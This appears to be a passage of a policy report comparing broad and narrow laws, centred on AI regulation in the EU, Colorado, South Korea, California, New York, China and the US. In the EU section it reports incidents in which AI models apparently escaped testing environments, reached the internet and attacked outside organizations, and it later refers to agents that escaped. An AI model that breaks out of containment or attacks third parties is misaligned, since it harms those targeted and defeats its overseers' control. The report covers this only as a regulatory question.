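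The usual view is that broad laws can cover unforeseen harms but spread staff thinly, while narrow laws work faster but leave gaps and become outdated. The cases partly support this. Italy could act on ChatGPT within months because the GDPR already applied, whereas American officials had to find an unused rule to deal with GoodRx. The EPA's missed deadlines and the small technical teams at Europe's privacy authorities also fit the view that broad laws spread staff thinly.

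The claim about speed does less well:

| Law | Type | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video privacy act | Targeted | Newspaper story, 1987 | Enactment, 1988 | 13 months |
| Children's online privacy act | Targeted | Enactment, 1998 | Rule takes effect, 2000 | 18 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Targeted | Framework treaty, 1985 | Entry into force, 1989 | About 4 years |
| Audio Home Recording Act | Targeted | First bills, 1987 | Enactment, 1992 | About 5 years |
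| GDPR | Omnibus | Proposal, 2012 | Application, 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| Health privacy rule | Targeted | Enactment, 1996 | Compliance date, 2003 | 6 years 8 months |
| TSCA's asbestos ban | Omnibus | EPA starts work, 1979 | Final rule, 2024 | 45 years |

The table times the laws from different starting points, so small gaps mean little. But the health rule took longer than the GDPR even though its time is counted only from when Congress passed the act. The two fastest laws dealt with problems that were easy to describe and had few organized defenders, which may explain their speed better than their narrowness does. Europeans also had an older data protection law while they waited for the GDPR.

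A broad law can cover a risk without protecting people from it. TSCA covered asbestos from the start, but people remained exposed for decades because the EPA couldn't meet the standard of proof. Narrow laws don't always become outdated. The Montreal Protocol began with weaker limits than the ozone layer needed, and its parties are still adding to them almost 40 years later. The home recording act, by contrast, was outdated at once. The clearest difference between the two is that the treaty's parties met regularly and had procedures for extending it. The FTC's power to update the children's privacy rule worked in a similar way.

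Some governments have combined broad and narrow laws. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a broad agreement to protect the ozone layer that supported research and the exchange of information. Limits on particular gases came only later, in the Montreal Protocol, which grew out of the convention. In the United States, Congress added a separate law on asbestos in schools in 1986 without waiting for the EPA's general asbestos rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* lists that law among TSCA's major amendments.

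A ministry could save staff by collecting information about many risks but setting binding limits on only a few. Suppose enforcing limits on one risk takes 12 officials and collecting information about it takes two. A law that set limits on 24 risks would need 288 officials. A law that let the ministry demand information about all 24 but set limits on only four would need (4 × 12) + (20 × 2) = 88. A ministry with 100 officials could enforce the second law from the first day and have enough people left to add limits on a fifth risk.

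## How AI laws have handled risks with different timing

Governments have passed both broad and narrow laws specifically on AI. The European Union and South Korea each cover present and catastrophic risks in one statute. Colorado wrote a law on automated decisions, California and New York wrote laws on catastrophic risks, and China has issued rules for one use of AI at a time. Outside China, none of these laws has had duties in force for two years, so they provide more evidence about when protection starts than about how well it works.

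### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems, meaning finished products and services, into four classes according to how people use them:

- **Prohibited uses** include social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions at work.
- **High-risk uses** include analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, to take the examples of Euronews (2025). This class also contains AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Developers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.
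- **Uses with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must identify themselves as machines, and image generators, which must mark what they produce.
- **Everything else** has almost no specific duties.

A second set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, whatever people use them for. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce dangers such as loss of control, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

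The first track mostly covers harms that people already suffer, and the second also covers possible catastrophes. Slow harms get little attention in either. Rules on hiring software, for instance, affect how an employer chooses among applicants but not how many entry-level jobs remain.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act included only the first track. Legislators added the second after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet the duties for general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025. The rules on hiring software, which were in the original proposal, will begin six years and seven months after it.

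The two sets of rules need different preparation. For the high-risk rules, the EU needs technical standards, working authorities in 27 countries and independent bodies to certify some products. For the general-purpose model rules, the Commission is the only supervisor, and the most demanding requirements apply to a small number of developers. Experts finished a voluntary code of practice for those developers in July 2025. These differences could explain the order of the dates, so the order is weak evidence that legislators cared more about catastrophe than about discrimination.

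### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Union's original AI law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), came into force on 1 August 2024 and set staged dates, up to August 2027, for its rules to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of those dates.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
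| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for generators already on sale |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
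| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: the standards and national authorities were late, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

The Commission first proposed that the rules for high-risk uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but job applicants will have to wait until December 2027 for the rules' protection, even if the standards are ready sooner.

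The change took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the hiring rules would have started. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council of member states followed on 29 June, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). A company that wanted to be ready for August had to spend money on preparing before it knew whether the date would change.

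Many people will wait beyond the new date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk rules to cover the systems that affect them. Systems already on the market on that date are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, and companies may keep selling identical copies. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Suppose employers replace or redesign a quarter of their remaining older hiring systems each year. After two years, the rules would cover 1 − 0.75² = 44 percent of the original group, more than five years after the Act became law. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve old systems.

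Applicants have some protection in the meantime, because discrimination is already illegal and the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. The EU could still have started the simpler duties on time, such as telling applicants that software has assessed them, which doesn't require a technical standard for measuring bias.

The Omnibus relaxed parts of the Act but also added a prohibition. The ban covers "nudification" apps and general image generators that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material. It took effect less than five months after legislators signed the text, which is fast for a broad law. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that might have helped with slow harms such as overreliance. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

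### One office for both tracks

The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office, which already supervised frontier models, in charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these added systems, the office can inspect premises, order access to a system, accept binding promises from a company and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. When a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected violation, the office has four months to say whether it will act.

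The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for this work but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Complaints about chatbots and tests for dangerous abilities may therefore compete for the same experts.

The first big test of the second track involves loss of control. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission told Bloomberg it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

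It isn't clear whether the Act covers the two incidents, because both took place during tests and the Act exempts research. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reports the argument that the Act does apply, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

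If the exemption applies, the EU's rule against loss of control won't cover the stage of development where these two failures occurred. A hiring program harms nobody until an employer uses it, so a rule that starts at the point of sale is early enough, but an AI agent can break out of a laboratory before its developer sells anything. Legislators who put both risks in one law should make the rules for each start at different stages of a product's life, as well as on different dates.

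### Colorado replaced its law before using it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered many uses of AI but dealt mainly with one harm, discrimination. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the act in 2025 but, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, did delay its start from February to June 2026.

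Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

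Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask it to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

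Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, so the first lawsuit over such a violation can't come before March 2027. xAI's case, which was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) appeared in May, could also cause a delay.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets the timetable for the detailed rules, which must be ready by 1 January. Public comments closed on 26 October at the earliest, leaving companies little time between the final rules and the law taking effect. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least 12 months between the two. Crenshaw (2026) objects in the Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*,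 that the attorney general has offered only a non-binding statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint about uncertainty is fair, and the statement also means that applicants shouldn't expect much enforcement in January.

The new law is weaker, but a small office can enforce it more easily. An official can check in minutes whether a company gave notice, while judging whether it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination might take months and require a statistician. The risk is that companies will meet the notice requirement but still use software that discriminates.

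A separate Colorado law on chatbots takes effect the same day. Operators must protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, a slow harm that most AI laws don't cover, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. They must also send the attorney general annual reports, which could show whether the safeguards work.

### South Korea started without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about 20 months after legislators introduced the first of the bills merged into it. The Act has one set of rules for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, loans and medical care, and another that sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

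The Korean government put its AI law into effect on schedule by holding back fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries. AWS sells AI services in Korea, so its approval shows that companies like the approach but not whether it protects anyone.

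Starting early revealed problems. After six months, companies still worried about how to tell which systems count as high-impact (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized the act for leaving it unclear who owed which duties, and for leaving victims without a good way to establish fault and get compensation when an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

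Legislators reacted quickly. A first set of amendments took effect on 21 July, covering public purchases of AI and support for vulnerable groups. Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament introduced nine more bills to change the act, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. They include proposals to:

- let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security
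- make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do
- add software that assigns work and manages employees to the high-impact list
- drop the labeling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as color correction

By early August, all nine were still going through parliament. Some would add duties to the act for catastrophic risks, while others would lighten its everyday duties.

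The EU waited for standards before applying its high-risk rules, while Korea applied its rules before everyone understood them. Korea's approach seems better for harms that are already happening, provided the grace period on fines ends on a fixed date. That grace period has given officials ten months to find out which definitions confuse people, but it has also spared companies that ignore the act from fines.

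### Narrow laws on catastrophe in California and New York

The first duties under California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, only a year after the bill was introduced. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a plan for managing the risk of such a catastrophe. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

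New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite parts of it, and its duties start on 1 January 2027.

Brundage thinks industry lobbying weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 requires a developer to publish some safety policy, however bad. The RAISE Act also requires the policy to be detailed, which Brundage says could mean "detailed garbage". Nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the policy.

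Brundage is right about the missing check, though California can penalize a company that breaks its own published plan. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that tests every model for 90 hours can be penalized if it promised 100, but not if it promised ten. The laws will work better if customers, journalists and investors compare the plans and embarrass the companies with weak ones.

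Another major reason SB 53 passed quickly is that it requires little. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the same risks. A legislature can often pass a reporting duty quickly because it costs companies little. The reports can later support a stronger rule, but they protect people directly only if somebody acts on them.

Both state laws use computing power as one test of which companies they cover. It may soon become a misleading indicator, as training cost did in the SB 1047 example. Qiao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier AI by what systems can do, without a fixed threshold. That is easier in a report than in a statute, because companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. As a compromise, SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year starting in 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

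### China's series of rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued a new set of rules, sometimes together with other agencies, as each use of AI became important:

| Subject | Public draft | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 12 months |
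| Generative AI services for the public | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |

These rules came much faster than the EU's high-risk duties, partly because an agency could write them without a vote in parliament. The regulator published its draft on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

The rules mostly cover present harms, but the 2022 rules also address one that develops slowly, by forbidding recommendation algorithms that get users addicted or lead them to spend too much. Catastrophic risks appear mainly in a government safety framework, which discusses loss of control but isn't binding.

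Chinese officials have enforced the rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. But the rules also control political speech, and those for generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values". A count of removed products therefore mixes protection from fraud with censorship. A democracy could copy the short, separate rules without copying their content, but its process would probably have to be slower and include more consultation.

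### American enforcement under older laws

American officials have acted against several AI harms without a new statute. The FTC can pursue unfair and deceptive business practices whatever technology a company uses. In December 2023 it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The FTC had alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

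State attorneys general have similar powers. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including a claim that its lending software put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Lending discrimination is one of the main harms Colorado's act was meant to prevent, and Massachusetts reached its settlement when that act had not yet taken effect.

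These cases support Rinehart's argument that existing law is a useful backstop for present harms, but they also show its limits. Rite Aid used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came three years after the company stopped. A new administration can also cancel earlier orders. In December 2025 the FTC canceled a year-old order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the White House called for a review of orders that burden AI.

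Existing consumer law is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. The FTC can punish a developer for lying about its safety tests, but that doesn't give it a general power to require the tests.

Congress has passed a few targeted measures but no general AI law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 gave online platforms a year to set up a way for people to report intimate images published without their consent, including AI fakes. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a report. This removal duty began about six months before the EU's ban on tools that make such images. The two measures complement each other, since the ban is meant to stop people from making the images and the Act requires platforms to remove any that are published.

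The states' role may be challenged. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The new Congress elected in November 2026 may be more willing to regulate. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so an American planner should expect state laws and older federal powers to provide most AI regulation in 2027.

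### How the laws compare

In the table, "first duty" means the first date on which companies had to comply with any part of the law, however small.

| Law | Main risks covered | Proposal to first duty | Changes | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Present and catastrophic | 3 years 9 months | High-risk rules postponed, new ban added | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
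| Colorado's act | Present | 2 years 9 months | Replaced before it started | None possible until 2027 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Present and catastrophic | 1 year 8 months | Amended within six months, nine more bills | Guidance, with fines on hold |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | 1 year | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 | Companies publish plans and must report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic | 1 year 10 months | Rewritten as a condition of signature | None possible until 2027 |
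| China's rules | Present, some slow | 4 to 12 months each | New rules for new uses | Action against thousands of products |
| Older American laws | Present | Already in force | One order canceled | Orders and settlements |

The AI Act partly supports the claim that technology overtakes broad laws before they apply. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Act was proposed, and legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. But they added them before they passed the law, and those duties began more than two years before the high-risk rules will. The bigger problem was that the EU set dates for its high-risk rules without making sure that the standards and authorities would exist by then.

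Colorado's experience doesn't fit the claim either. Changes in hiring and lending software had not made the 2024 act obsolete by 2026. The act had powerful opponents, and its delayed start gave them two years to attack it. The same can happen to a narrow law, as the rewriting of the RAISE Act shows. Delay seems to put a law at greater risk than breadth does, and a legislature can reduce that risk by having a few low-cost duties take effect immediately.

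Narrow laws leave gaps, but seeing which ones matter requires looking at a government's whole portfolio. SB 53 doesn't cover unfair hiring, but California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which start to apply on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's law. California's rules exempt many small businesses and apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision, while Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size and also covers software that only assists with a decision. If a firm with 20 employees uses a software-generated score to help choose whom to interview, Colorado's law can apply, but California's rules probably don't.

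Broad laws have gaps too. The AI Act may not apply to the tests in which AI agents escaped, and it will exempt old hiring systems until their developers redesign them. Almost no law in the table, broad or narrow, covers slow harms such as the loss of entry-level jobs. These harms involve no single product to ban or incident to report, so a ministry may need to address them through training and schools instead of an AI law.

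The last column of the table lists actions such as published plans, fines and removed apps, which are easier to count than fair decisions but are not evidence that people suffer less harm. Colorado offers an unusual chance to collect better evidence. Researchers could send matched pairs of invented job applications, identical except for names that suggest different ethnic groups, to employers in Colorado and its neighboring states. If the gap in replies shrinks in Colorado after 1 January but stays the same in the neighboring states, the law is probably helping. Researchers would need to send the first batch this month.
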